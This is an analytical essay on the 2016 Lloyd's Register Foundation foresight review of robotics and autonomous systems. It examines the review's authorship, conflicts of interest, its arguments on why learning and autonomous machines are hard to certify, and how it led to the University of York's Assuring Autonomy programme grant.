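# The Lloyd's Register Foundation Foresight Review of Robotics and Autonomous Systems (2016)

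## Who commissioned the review, who wrote it and how

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) is a report of about sixty pages on what robots and self-directing software could do for the safety of people and infrastructure, and on the obstacles to this. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity, commissioned it, and five robotics specialists wrote it. Most of the Foundation's income at the time came from the profits of a company that inspects ships and oil rigs. The review matters to the funding of AI safety because within nine months the Foundation had awarded the University of York £10 million for a programme on how to show that autonomous systems, including ones that learn, are safe enough to use. When the University of York (2017) announced the programme, its staff cited the review for the finding that assuring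 and regulating such systems was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them.

### The Foundation and its foresight reviews

That company is Lloyd's Register, which began in 1760 as a not-for-profit safety body. In 2012 it converted from an industrial and provident society into a company limited by shares, Lloyd's Register Group, and the new Foundation took all the shares. The Foundation's *Strategy 2014–2020* (2014) attributes the conversion to changes in the law on public benefit, and describes a "clear separation" between the charity's work and the company's profit-making. The company sells assurance, which means it checks ships, energy plants and other costly, dangerous equipment against technical rules, many of which it writes itself.

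In the year to June 2016 the Foundation had an income of £29 million, of which £20.2 million came from the assurance company and the rest from investments, according to its *Review 2016* (2016). The next year the company contributed £44 million out of £53.8 million. The Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) puts the company's donations at £5.0 million out of £13.0 million, so the Foundation relied less on the company's profits by then than in 2016.

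In 2015/16, 95% of the Foundation's new awards were what it calls directive, meaning that it looked for projects itself instead of waiting for applicants to propose them. With a staff of 17 in 2017, it needed a way to decide what to look for, and it used foresight reviews to do this. The Foundation picked a technology, asked an outside specialist to lead a study of it, published the result and then designed its funding calls around the findings. In its 2014 strategy, it set the horizon at three to ten years and told staff to look for "white space", meaning research topics with little or no funding where the Foundation's money could make a significant difference.

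Robotics was the fifth subject in the series, after nanotechnology and big data in 2014 and resilience engineering and structural integrity in late 2015. By the time the robotics review appeared, three of the four earlier subjects had led to programmes worth £9 million to £10 million each. In an early notice, Lloyd's Register Foundation said the new review would consider how people could develop such systems safely and how the systems might themselves reduce risk. It said the purpose was to guide its grant giving.

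### Authors, workshop and consultation

David Lane led the work. Lane was Professor of Autonomous Systems Engineering at Heriot-Watt University and director of the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics. The other principal authors were:

- David Bisset, managing director of iTechnic Ltd
- Rob Buckingham, a director at the UK Atomic Energy Authority and head of RACE, its robotics centre
- Geoff Pegman, managing director of R U Robots Limited
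- Tony Prescott, Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience at the University of Sheffield and director of the Sheffield Centre for Robotics

All five build robots or run organisations that do, and none has a job title in safety engineering or certification. Lane was an advocate for the technology as well as an expert on it. He led the development of Britain's national robotics strategy in 2013 and 2014. In *Robotics and autonomous systems*, an article for the engineering magazine Ingenia in June 2016, he argued that Britain should embrace robotics fully or hand the market to other countries. Several sentences from that article, about a revolution that "is changing everything that moves", reappear almost unchanged in the review's executive summary.

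The authors met in January 2016 to settle the review's structure and choose whom to invite onto an expert panel. They also opened an online questionnaire to anyone interested in the field. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Invitation to contribute to the Lloyd's Register Foundation RAS Foresight Review Survey* lists eight starting themes: system design, the protection of assets, big data, local data, public attitudes, regulation and procurement, human and social factors, and the internet. The list includes the related theme of regulation but doesn't name assurance or certification, so the heavy emphasis on assurance in the final recommendations seems to have developed during the work. The invitation also names two of the Foundation's staff as team members: Richard Clegg, its chief executive, and Ruth Boumphrey, its director of research. It gives May 2016 as the approximate publication date,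 but the review came out five months later.

The panel met on 3 and 4 March 2016 at the Foundation's offices in London. Lane and colleagues name 23 members, 14 from outside the Foundation and its company. Five of the 14 worked in industry or finance, at Dyson, Arup, the engineering research organisation TWI, Quasset and Primnext. Three held public posts: the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, the head of strategy at the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, and an associate director of the Natural Environment Research Council. The other six were a lawyer from the firm Bristows, an ethicist from Yale, a sociologist from the London School of Economics, a designer, an electrical engineer from the National University of Singapore and a computer scientist from Imperial College London. Nobody on the list came from a safety regulator or an insurer, although both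 would have to accept any new way of certifying a robot.

Of the remaining nine, three worked for the Foundation and six for Lloyd's Register. The six were the largest group from any single employer and included the company's global head of electrotechnical systems and the technical director of its management-systems business.

The questionnaire closed on 3 April, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's consultation page. That was a month after the workshop, so the panel probably met without the full set of answers. The review thanks 36 respondents by name but does not give their employers. One of them, Gary Pogson, was working for the Lloyd's Register group by January 2017, according to the Foundation's next annual review, *It all adds up* (2017). Without affiliations, readers cannot tell how many of the other 35 also worked for the group.

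Lane presented the finished review at the Foundation's first international conference, which drew more than 300 people to London on 13 and 14 October 2016.

### What the terms mean

In the review, "robotics and autonomous systems" (RAS) means machines and software that sense their surroundings, reason about what is happening, make or revise plans, and act. In this usage, a robot has a body, but an autonomous system can be software alone, such as a program that makes its own decisions on a financial exchange.

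Lane and colleagues distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones such as dishwashers, car washes and anti-lock brakes. An automatic machine runs through a fixed cycle, and its designers put each sensor exactly where it will take the one reading, such as a water level or wheel speed, that triggers the next step. An autonomous system has to interpret surroundings that its designers did not lay out, and it changes its decisions as those surroundings change. This difference matters a lot to anyone who has to vouch for the machine, because an engineer can list nearly everything a dishwasher will encounter but cannot do the same for a self-driving car on a public road.

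In practice, the distinction is less clear than the glossary suggests. The authors count aircraft autopilots as RAS, yet they describe an autopilot as an algorithmic copy of instrument flying, which sounds much closer to the dishwasher than to the car. It is probably best to read the two words as ends of a scale. A remotely operated underwater vehicle that holds its own position while a pilot on a ship directs the task falls somewhere in the middle.

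The glossary also reflects the period in which the review was written. It describes machine learning as networks loosely modelled on the brain, which people train on large amounts of labelled data and then use to classify new data. That was a fair description of the most visible work in 2016, but it leaves out systems that learn by trial and error.

The Foresight Review has no glossary entry for assurance, although it says that most of its recommendations concern it. The word and related terms are easiest to explain with one of the review's own examples, the pressure vessel. This is a closed steel tank, common in the oil and gas industry, that holds fluid at high pressure and can kill people if it bursts. To inspect one, workers first physically disconnect it from the plant, since shutting the valves is not safe enough. They vent it until the vapour falls to a safe level. Someone in protective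 equipment then climbs in, cleans it, examines it and repairs it if necessary. Finally, the crew seals the vessel, tests it and reconnects it. The plant loses output throughout this process.

Several distinct things are going on here:

- **Verification** is checking the vessel against its specification, for instance whether the wall is still as thick as the design requires.
- **Validation** is checking that the specification is right for the intended use. A wall can match the drawing perfectly and still be wrong for the gas that the plant now puts through it.
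- **Certification** is the formal statement, from a body with the authority to make it, that the vessel meets set requirements.
- A **safety case** is the structured argument that this vessel is acceptably safe to run in this plant, together with the evidence for each step: design calculations, weld tests, thickness readings, past rates of corrosion.

Assurance covers all of these. It means using evidence to give people justified confidence that a thing is acceptably safe for a stated use. The review does not use the term "safety case", but safety engineers rely heavily on safety cases, and York's researchers later built their method for machine learning around them.

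If a robot inspects the vessel instead of a worker, nobody has to breathe the remaining vapour, the shutdown is shorter, and the operator can inspect more often and more thoroughly. But the certificate then depends on what the robot reported. If nobody can vouch for the robot, it becomes what the Foresight Review of Robotics and Autonomous Systems calls "the limiting assurance factor for the complete asset". The review goes further and describes self-certification, in which robots and sensors built into the vessel would continuously demonstrate its fitness while it runs, reducing or perhaps eliminating the need for periodic visits. All of this requires a specification to test against, and a machine that keeps learning after its tests may no longer behave as it did when it passed them.

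### What kind of evidence it is

The review is structured expert opinion. Its authors chose a panel, talked with it for two days, collected written comments from outside and wrote up the result. They report no systematic search of the research literature and no vote, and they do not record who disagreed or about what. They also do not separate the panel's conclusions from the respondents' comments or the five authors' existing views. The timelines near the end run to 15 years and include no probabilities or explanation of how they were produced.

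The review has 14 footnotes. Two cite Wikipedia, and most of the rest cite government programmes and policy documents. Its list of 38 items of further reading includes Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots, a dozen or so works on jobs and skills, and market studies from banks and consultancies. None of the titles is about verification, certification or safety cases. The authors' statement that ways of assuring systems that learn "have still to be developed" is therefore the judgement of well-placed people, and readers cannot find out from the review which existing methods they considered and rejected.

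That is a weaker basis than a survey of methods, though how much weaker depends on the claim. Specialists who work with a technology every day can judge fairly well whether a tool is missing, because they would be among the first to want it. They are less reliable on how fast robots will spread or how glad the public will be to have them, and on those subjects the review leans towards promotion. In the foreword, Lane and Clegg write that the findings "shine a light on the positive contribution robots will make to society".

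There is also a possible conflict of interest. The Foundation, which owns the assurance company Lloyd's Register, paid for a study that recommends more work on assurance. Company staff sat on the panel, and the Foundation's chief executive signed the foreword. If robots need certificates, Lloyd's Register could sell them. In 2016/17 the Foundation also put £40 million back into the company's share capital to pay for acquisitions, and in *It all adds up* Clegg credited closer work between the Foundation and the group with helping to identify areas for investment. Some of the outside experts had an interest too, because their organisations received Foundation support. Arup and the National University of Singapore each received £10 million in the financial year of the workshop, and TWI led a research centre that the Foundation supported. The review states plainly who owns Lloyd's Register but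 contains no declaration of interests.

However, the Foundation's charitable purpose is high technical standards for the safety of life and property, so it would be expected to care about assurance whatever it owned. Lane and colleagues say they emphasised assurance because the Foundation could add something there that other funders were not adding. The recommendations are therefore about where one charity should spend its money, which is a narrower question than what robotics most needed.

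The best evidence of the review's independence is its recommendation to study self-certification, which it warns could change how the assurance industry does business. Assets that certify themselves would have less need of visiting inspectors, and Lloyd's Register sells inspection. A company worried only about its present trade would be unlikely to want its owner, the Foundation, to pay for that research. The recommendation could also be self-interested, because a firm facing disruption has good reason to learn about it early, and the review says self-certification could add value for the assurance industry as well as for asset owners. On balance, the conflict of interest seems more likely to have affected the choice of subject than the accuracy of the main technical finding, which concerns whether anyone in 2016 knew how to certify a machine that learns. Readers can check the engineering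 reasons for that finding without trusting the funder.

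## Why existing methods could not assure autonomous and learning machines

The Lloyd's Register Foundation Foresight Review of Robotics and Autonomous Systems claims that robots can make people and assets safer, but that an unassured robot limits the assurance of everything it works on. The review never sets out in one place why existing methods could not assure autonomous and learning machines. Readers have to piece the argument together from the chapters on assets and design and from the recommendations, and some steps have much better support than others.

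### The safety benefits and the truck statistic

Lane and colleagues sort the benefits into six kinds. Robots can take over hazardous work, as when remotely operated vehicles took over from the divers who maintained North Sea oil platforms in the 1970s. They can do part of a task, such as carrying material through mine passages that people no longer enter. They can support someone physically, for instance with an exoskeleton that takes the strain of lifting. They can inspect equipment such as the pressure vessel, and enter places people can't, such as a collapsed building. They can also catch errors in critical work, for example by warning a surgeon about a hidden blood vessel.

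The chapter illustrates these benefits with examples. Its only statistic, from a pie chart, is that human factors were the main cause of 85.2% of truck accidents. The figure comes from *European Truck Accident Causation* (2007), a study that the International Road Transport Union (IRU), a road-haulage industry body, launched with the European Commission. Investigators went to the scene of 624 accidents in seven countries, each involving at least one truck over 3.5 tonnes and at least one injured person. For each accident, they identified the cause that had contributed most.

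The review does not mention that the 85.2% covers errors by anyone on the road, including car drivers and pedestrians, or that truck drivers were responsible for only a quarter of those cases. Truck drivers' errors were therefore the main cause of about 21% of all the accidents (0.852 × 0.25 = 0.213).

Automating trucks could prevent more or less than 21% of accidents. An automated truck might brake soon enough to avoid some collisions that other people start, but it would also make mistakes of its own. The review mentions tiredness several times as a human weakness, but IRU found fatigue to be the main cause of only 6% of the accidents, though it warned that fatigue is hard to prove. Driving too fast for the conditions, ignoring the rules at intersections and changing lanes badly were more common causes, and a machine could plausibly do better at all of them. The chart is decent evidence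 that people make many avoidable errors on the road, but it doesn't show how often a machine would go wrong in their place, which an assurer needs to know.

### Testing against a specification

Certification typically depends on having a specification to test against. Lane and colleagues give the example of a robot that welds car bodies on a production line. It repeats the same movements behind barriers, and interlocks protect the operators. Engineers can describe and test nearly everything that should happen inside that space, although Lane and colleagues concede that even this arrangement is not foolproof.

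A robot in a street or a home works in an unpredictable setting. The Foresight Review of Robotics and Autonomous Systems states that engineers cannot, by definition, identify all the critical conditions in such a setting in advance. They may also struggle to tell which conditions are critical, and they may be unable to reproduce the critical ones often enough to test them during development. The review's example is collision avoidance in a driverless car, which a team can't test by repeatedly sending real pedestrians into the road at random moments.

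The words "by definition" overstate the difficulty. Engineers have never been able to list everything that an aircraft or a ship will meet, but authorities still certify both. They can do this partly because a crew is on board to deal with whatever the designers left out, and partly because similar machines have been in service for decades. A new kind of autonomous machine has neither a crew nor that record, so it is much harder to certify, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

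The review also reports that people in the field still regard testing the whole system as the only way to validate an autonomous machine. It recommends "living laboratories", real sites where developers can run prototypes for long hours, but does not estimate how many hours would be enough.

### How many miles a test would take

Kalra and Paddock worked out the answer for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. The calculation below is not from the review, which does not cite their report.

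Suppose that a car has the same small chance p of a fatal failure in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures, and who wants confidence C that the true rate is below p, needs enough miles that a car with rate p would have had only a 1 − C chance of such a clean run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

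American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

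Showing that the car is better than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence. For the second row, the test must also have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
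| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Test-driving can therefore reveal quite a lot about crashes and minor harm. Deaths are the problem, because they are so rare per mile.

A larger fleet of two thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under eight months at the same pace. But a fleet of that size on public roads is already close to deployment, so much of the evidence would arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) presents this as a dilemma. Cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but an early crash might turn the public against the whole industry.

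The formula also treats every mile as a trial of the same car. If the maker changes the software after 275 million miles without a death, those miles measure the failure rate of the old version, and the new version's rate is unknown. If the change made the car ten times as deadly, it would still have about a one in three chance of covering its next 10 million miles without killing anyone (e^−1.09 ≈ 0.34), so a retest of that length could easily miss the increase. Kalra and Paddock conclude that verifying changes statistically will take many millions of miles. Engineers may be able to keep some of the old evidence if they can show that the change has no effect on, say, emergency braking, but they would have to show this from how the car works because a mileage total is not enough.

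### Machines that learn after the test

A machine that learns in operation changes its own software. Lane and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary robot, which has a fixed set of basic actions. Its planner chooses their order, and its sensors fill in details such as the position of an object it must reach. The robot's behaviour varies, but an engineer can examine all the parts that make it up. A learning robot could in principle rewrite the actions themselves, for instance by altering one that keeps failing. This would be very useful in an unfamiliar place, but Lane and colleagues write that it is hard to certify because typically nothing governs what the robot learns, so nobody can predict how it will behave in given circumstances.

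For the mileage calculation, each lesson a robot learns may count as a new version of the machine. A company that updates its software knows when the change happened and can order a retest, but a robot that learns on the job can gradually move away from its tested behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. According to the review, robots will also share what they learn across a whole class of assets. An inspection robot that wrongly learned to ignore a certain pattern of corrosion might then pass that error on to every robot that inspects the same kind of vessel.

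The Foresight Review describes one possible solution, in which the developer trains the system, switches off its learning before the verification and validation tests, and leaves it off afterwards. The machine in use is then the same as the one that passed the tests. According to the review, this "loses some of the potential" of the technology. The loss may be smaller than that suggests, since a machine with its learning switched off can still collect data, which its maker can use to train and test a new version. However, the machine can't adapt on the spot.

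More seriously, switching learning off does nothing about unpredictable settings. A fixed system can still meet a situation that nobody tested, and the review raises the question of how anyone could verify a machine for unknown situations. The review does not discuss a further difficulty, which is that developers often use machine learning because they can't write the rule they want, such as which patterns in a camera image count as a pedestrian. Without that rule, testers lack a full specification even for a system that never changes again. Researchers at York later worked on this problem in AMLAS, their method for assuring machine-learning components.

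The review says that assurance approaches for learning systems are still undeveloped, that certifying systems that learn and adapt "may be difficult", and that it is "not clear" how to offer certification, but it does not call certification impossible. In its timeline, assurance processes for learning systems emerge in five to ten years, between 2021 and 2026. The same timeline has machine learning improving control and perception within the first five years, apparently before there would be an established way to assure systems that learn. The University of York's 2017 summary put assurance and regulation among the biggest obstacles. This is a stronger claim than the review makes, since the review does not rank the obstacles and also discusses investment risk, skills and public trust at length.

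### Software integrity levels

Safety engineers already had methods for critical software. The review refers to software integrity levels (SIL), though engineers more often expand the abbreviation as "safety integrity level". The more harm a failure could do, the higher the level, and the more rigorous the process developers must follow to design, write and check the code. Lane and colleagues accept that developers can use these methods to assure robot software from the outset.

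The Foresight Review objects to the cost of work at the higher levels, which could make a robot uneconomic. It suggests reducing the demand on the software by building in fault detection, so that the robot can continue in a limited way after a fault if that is acceptable. The detector needs a low rate of false alarms, or it will repeatedly stop a robot that is working properly. The review also says developers should assure software libraries from other companies, or at least isolate them so that an error in one doesn't bring down the rest of the software. It gives no cost figures, so readers cannot judge how often the expense would make a robot uneconomic.

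Integrity levels were developed for software that people write line by line from stated requirements. A trained network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, so a reviewer can check every line of the program and still not know what the network will do with an unusual image. Even unlimited money would not solve this problem, so cost is probably not the main difficulty in assuring machine learning.

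### Handing control back to a person

Designers commonly expect a human operator to take over when a robot cannot decide what to do. Lane and colleagues call it a myth that even skilled operators can do this suddenly. They describe a car that encounters fog or smoke after driving itself for some time. Whether the driver copes depends on how much there is to take in, how soon the critical moment comes, how skilled the driver is and how closely they were paying attention. Lane and colleagues expect the problem to grow as robots improve, because the situations that still defeat the robot will be more complex.

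The claim is stronger in the body of the chapter, which reports evidence that people "cannot do so safely", than in the key points, where they "may not be able to re-engage" fast enough. The support for both versions is thin, consisting of a *Vanity Fair* article about Air France 447, the airliner whose crew lost control over the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected, and a briefing from the aircraft maker Airbus. The Foresight Review also mentions the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, without a source. Accidents like these show that a handover can go badly, but a collection of accidents leaves out the handovers that went well.

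Researchers have since studied handover in cars in much more detail. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a designer who plans for the average will leave them without enough time. The recommended warnings in the experiments that the review tabulates are between 5 and 15 seconds.

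A driver who has started to steer may still steer badly. In *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), drivers in a simulator read a text for about six minutes while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, with two faster cars coming up in the next lane. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 hit something.

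That is a collision rate of 44%, but it is not an estimate for ordinary roads. The researchers chose the scenario because it had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study. No comparison group drove manually throughout, so some of the 50 might have crashed anyway. On the other hand, these drivers had practised taking over twice, knew that the car might ask them to, and had more warning than some real cars give. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), one car alerted its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before.

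The evidence gives less support to the review's view of attention. The review's executive summary makes an exception for operators who have "maintained a thorough situational awareness", meaning they know what is around them and what is likely to happen next. The successful drivers in the simulator remembered the surrounding traffic somewhat better, but studies discussed in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that greater awareness did not always lead to faster or better takeovers. One of them also found that mental stress made takeovers worse. Designers therefore can't assume that an alert operator will take over well, although alertness helps.

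More than half of the drivers got through a deliberately hard test, so "cannot" is too strong as a statement about people. The claim is still good advice to designers, because nobody would certify a mechanical backup that failed in 44% of the emergencies it was there for. The experiments also suggest that the problem lies partly in how much notice the machine gives, which designers can influence. Earlier warnings improve takeovers up to a point, although Liang and colleagues caution that drivers may dismiss a very early one as a false alarm. But a car can give ten seconds' notice only if it detects that far ahead that it is about to meet something it can't handle, and it often won't be able to do so in the unpredictable settings the review is concerned with.

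Lane and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on "failing well". They argue that it may be safer for the robot to keep making decisions, including the decision to pause, than to hand a crisis to someone who is not ready for it. Later research gives this some support. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) summarises the work of two teams that found cases in which drivers could hardly ever bring the car back under stable control. Both teams recommended that the car stop itself without asking the driver. In the simulator study, 41 of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision did so by stopping or slowing sharply before changing lanes, which a car could also do by itself.

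Stopping can also be dangerous. The obstacle in that experiment was itself a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Designers have to work out how each machine can fail safely in each place where it might fail, and then test that behaviour too.

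## The nine recommendations and the route to the York grant

Lane and colleagues end the review with nine "suggested priority areas" for the Foundation, sorted into four groups. One of the nine areas is how to certify machines that learn. The table shows what they asked for in each area and how the Foundation ranked the areas a few months later, when it invited outside organisations to express an interest.

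| Group | Priority area | What the authors asked for | Rank in the 2017 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and sharing | Open data standards | A body to look into common, secure formats for data on the condition of assets | Other interest |
| | Open data sets | Large collections of asset data that include confirmed failures, with an "honest broker" to hold them | Other interest |
| | Shared curation of robot knowledge | An open platform from which any robot could fetch maintenance records, procedures and predictions of where to look | Main focus |
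| Assurance and certification | Asset self-certification | A study of how much assurance an asset could give of itself while running, and of the effect on regulators, risk and cost | Main focus |
| | Assurance of learning systems | An investigation of how to certify a machine that goes on learning or meets unknown situations | Main focus |
| Security and resilience | Cybersecurity | Scoping work with security researchers, and perhaps a public challenge to hack a robot | Other interest |
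| | Software integrity | Cheaper ways to meet integrity standards, built-in fault detection and containment of other companies' code | Main focus |
| Public trust, understanding and skills | Ethical frameworks | International ethical standards, for example for "no-win" decisions | Other interest |
| | Assured skills | Support for training from school to professional level | Other interest |

None of the nine recommendations has a cost estimate, a deadline or a named organisation to carry it out, and some of the requests are small. The authors wanted a feasibility study and a quick trial of self-certification. After describing the problem with learning systems, they wrote only that "a more detailed investigation into this is required", which does not suggest a five-year programme costing £12 million. An appendix adds some ideas from the workshop and the consultation for getting quick results,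 such as prize competitions and trial sites on naval ships and new metro lines.

### The search for white space

According to Lane and colleagues, the recommendations are mostly about the assurance of autonomous systems, although only two of them come under that heading. The claim holds if one also counts areas that serve assurance indirectly. For example, researchers would use the open data sets to compare ways of assuring assets, and the skills plans include sending robotics students to work in the assurance industry. Cybersecurity and ethics are harder to connect to assurance.

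The Foresight Review explains the emphasis on assurance by "white space", meaning neglect by other funders. Public and private programmes in Europe, Asia and North America were already paying for much of the work on how robots sense, plan, move and deal with people, so the Foundation could probably have added little there. Assurance seemed to be missing from those programmes, and the Foundation knew the subject through its company. The Foresight Review also expects progress on assurance to affect how engineers design and build robots, so a grant for assurance might influence work that others were paying for.

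The review does not show that assurance was neglected. It lists what other programmes cover and treats the rest as a gap, without checking who was already working on assurance. The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, an account of research impact for a national assessment, dates the university's work on the safety of autonomous systems to the early 2000s. In 2017 its researchers published a method for keeping a safety case up to date while software adapts itself in use. The field therefore existed before the review, though the review may still have been right that it had little money.

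### From nine areas to one

To turn the nine recommendations into a programme, Lloyd's Register Foundation called for expressions of interest by 28 February 2017. The call gave "primary focus" to self-certification, learning systems, software integrity and shared robot knowledge, and listed the other five recommendations as further interests. The four primary areas included both assurance areas but nothing from the group on public trust and skills.

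The call gives no reason for this ranking. Some of the five may have been less neglected. Cybersecurity, for instance, already had PETRAS, a £10 million British consortium on the safety and security of internet-connected devices. The Foundation gave PETRAS £250,000 in December 2016, two months after the review came out, but does not link the grant to the review.

More than four months after publishing the review, the Foundation used the call partly to find out which companies and research organisations were already active in the white space. Staff wrote that this was their first step and that they did not want to duplicate work done elsewhere. The Foundation was not yet asking for full proposals. It offered "potential collaboration in a network or programme", without naming a sum.

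The call drew more than 80 responses, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation annual review for 2017. The Foundation held two workshops in March to help define a programme, then chose to focus on the assurance of autonomous systems. This focus is wider than the recommendation on learning systems, because it includes machines that never learn in use, but much narrower than the four areas in the call. The annual review covers the process in only a short paragraph and does not list the respondents or give reasons for the choice.

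Self-certification, a main focus of the call, seems to have lost the most prominence. *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, a 2018 set of slides by the York professor Kelly, lists 14 barriers to assurance that the programme would work on. They include adaptation, handover, verification and the training of AI, but not self-certification. The closest items in the slides are monitoring and "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers would revise while a system is running.

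The Foundation may have avoided a subject that was awkward for its inspection company, or the other proposals may have been better. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the responses. The review's recommendation of the study is therefore only weak evidence that the Foundation itself is independent.

### The award to York

The Foundation awarded York the £10 million before its financial year ended on 30 June 2017, at most four months after the call closed. It made 21 grants worth £22.8 million that year, so York received about 44% of the total. The only other grant of that size went to a consortium that included the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, for a project on accident records.

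In the annual review, the Lloyd's Register Foundation listed York's grant under "accelerating the application of research" rather than under its theme for excellent science. It wanted York to bring the developers of autonomous systems together with the people who have to assure them, and to work out "routes to acceptance" for the technology. This was a more practical task than the investigation Lane and colleagues had requested.

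The University of York (2017) announced the award on 9 November, together with £2 million of its own. The new Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) would run for an initial five years under John McDermid, a software safety specialist. According to Kelly, the contract began in January 2018 and York's £2 million was for management and leadership.

Kelly writes that the York programme lacked both the resources and the expertise to solve the problem alone, and that other organisations were to do significant parts of the work. At the official launch on 5 July 2018, McDermid offered between £100,000 and £500,000 each for up to ten real-world trial projects (University of York, *AAIP press release*, 2018). Ten awards of £500,000 would have used half of the Foundation's money.

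The £10 million is rounded. The University of York records £9,556,874 for what appears to be this award, in a grant list that accompanies its impact account. That is about 40% of the £24.2 million on the list and more than twice the next largest entry. The group had existed for decades, but the Foundation's money must have let it work on a larger scale.

### Why York

In its annual reviews and announcements, the Foundation does not explain why it chose York or mention any rival bids. The call's 80 or so responses don't show whether there were any, because they were expressions of interest, and some may have come from organisations that only wanted to join a network.

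York was a plausible choice for a funder that wanted regulators to accept its results, because its researchers already wrote regulators' standards. They had worked on safety-critical software for about 30 years and had taught a master's course in the subject since 1995. According to the University of York, McDermid was the lead author of a British defence standard on safety, and Kelly joined the committee behind ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, to draft its material on safety cases. The university wrote this account to impress assessors, and some of its larger claims, such as an influence on projects worth more than £100 billion, need caution, but authorship of a published standard is easy to check.

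The choice of York also removes the possible worry that the panel, in recommending research in its own field, was recommending a grant for itself. The Foundation paid safety engineers to lead the work on a problem that robot builders had identified. None of the five authors or the outside panel members was from York, and none of the 36 people thanked in the review for written comments appears in Kelly's list of the programme's team.

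### How far the review caused the grant

The Foundation and York both trace the programme to the review. In the call, the Foundation described the planned programme as "one outcome" of the review. Its chief executive, Richard Clegg, wrote in the 2017 annual review that the York grant was "building on" the foresight review, and Kelly called the programme "a response to the review". Foundation staff later wrote in *Sculpting complex safety data*, a notice about a draft British standard for AI in healthcare, that the findings "inspired" the Foundation and York to invest.

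Both organisations benefit from the story that a careful study led to a large grant, which is a reason for a little caution about what they wrote afterwards. The call is better evidence because staff wrote it before the workshops and the award. Its nine areas of interest also come directly from the review.

However, the Foundation used such reviews to guide its spending, as the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics told possible respondents while the authors were still collecting comments. Earlier reviews had already led to grants of much the same size. When the Lloyd's Register Foundation launched the robotics review, it listed them:

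- £10 million for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, after the review of big data
- £9 million for three international consortia, after the review of nanotechnology
- £10 million for a programme with the engineering firm Arup, after the review of resilience engineering

The Foundation announced the Arup programme on the same day it launched the robotics review. In the Foundation's *Curiosity, connected* (2018), Clegg wrote that its larger grants could be £10 million to £15 million over five to ten years. The sum York received therefore looks like the Foundation's usual amount for a large programme, and nobody seems to have calculated it from the cost of assuring autonomous systems.

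The Foundation's reviews did not automatically lead to large grants. The review of structural integrity led to a roadmap for the safe use of 3D-printed parts. The Foundation published a review of energy storage in the same financial year as the robotics review, but a year later, in *Curiosity, connected*, staff still planned to look for a gap in which they "could consider grant funding". If Lane and colleagues had found nothing distinctive for the Foundation to do, it might have taken as long to fund robotics.

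Most likely, the Foundation was already inclined to spend about £10 million on robotics, and the review directed the money towards assurance. The review may have had less influence than that, because an engineering-safety charity that owns an assurance company could well have chosen assurance without help, and the Foundation itself reduced the nine areas to one after its call and workshops.

York then described the problem a little differently from the review. The university ranked assurance and regulation among the biggest obstacles, which Lane and colleagues had not done. It also said that safety and assurance "are well understood in many domains", but that some of the organisations developing the new machines did not know established safety practice. Part of the remedy, on this view, is to teach roboticists what safety engineers already know, whereas the review puts more emphasis on methods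 that nobody has yet developed. The York group had taught safety engineering since 1995, so it was well placed to notice this gap in roboticists' knowledge. The two views are compatible but call for different work, and the York programme included both training and research.

### The other recommendations

Parts of several other recommendations appeared in the York programme in a changed form. The Foundation's money paid for training and for a "Body of Knowledge" built by York, which the Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* describes as a free online resource for people who develop or regulate autonomous systems. The review had recommended a similar pool of shared knowledge, but Lane and colleagues wanted robots themselves to consult it, for instance to find out which part of a plant needs inspection.

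On ethics, the University of York reports that its researchers wrote about who is accountable when a machine takes over a clinician's decision. This work contributes to the debate but falls well short of the international standards the review called for.

Two smaller grants from 2016/17 funded work that closely resembles self-certification. The Lloyd's Register Foundation gave £246,500 to a consortium that was fitting a 3D-printed steel bridge in Amsterdam with a system to sense and interpret its own condition. The consortium also planned to publish the data, which is close to what the authors wanted from open data sets. Another £600,000 went towards permanent sensors for liquefied natural gas tanks, to spare people the hazards of inspecting them by hand. The Foundation presents neither grant as a result of the review, and its interest in such sensors may predate the review.

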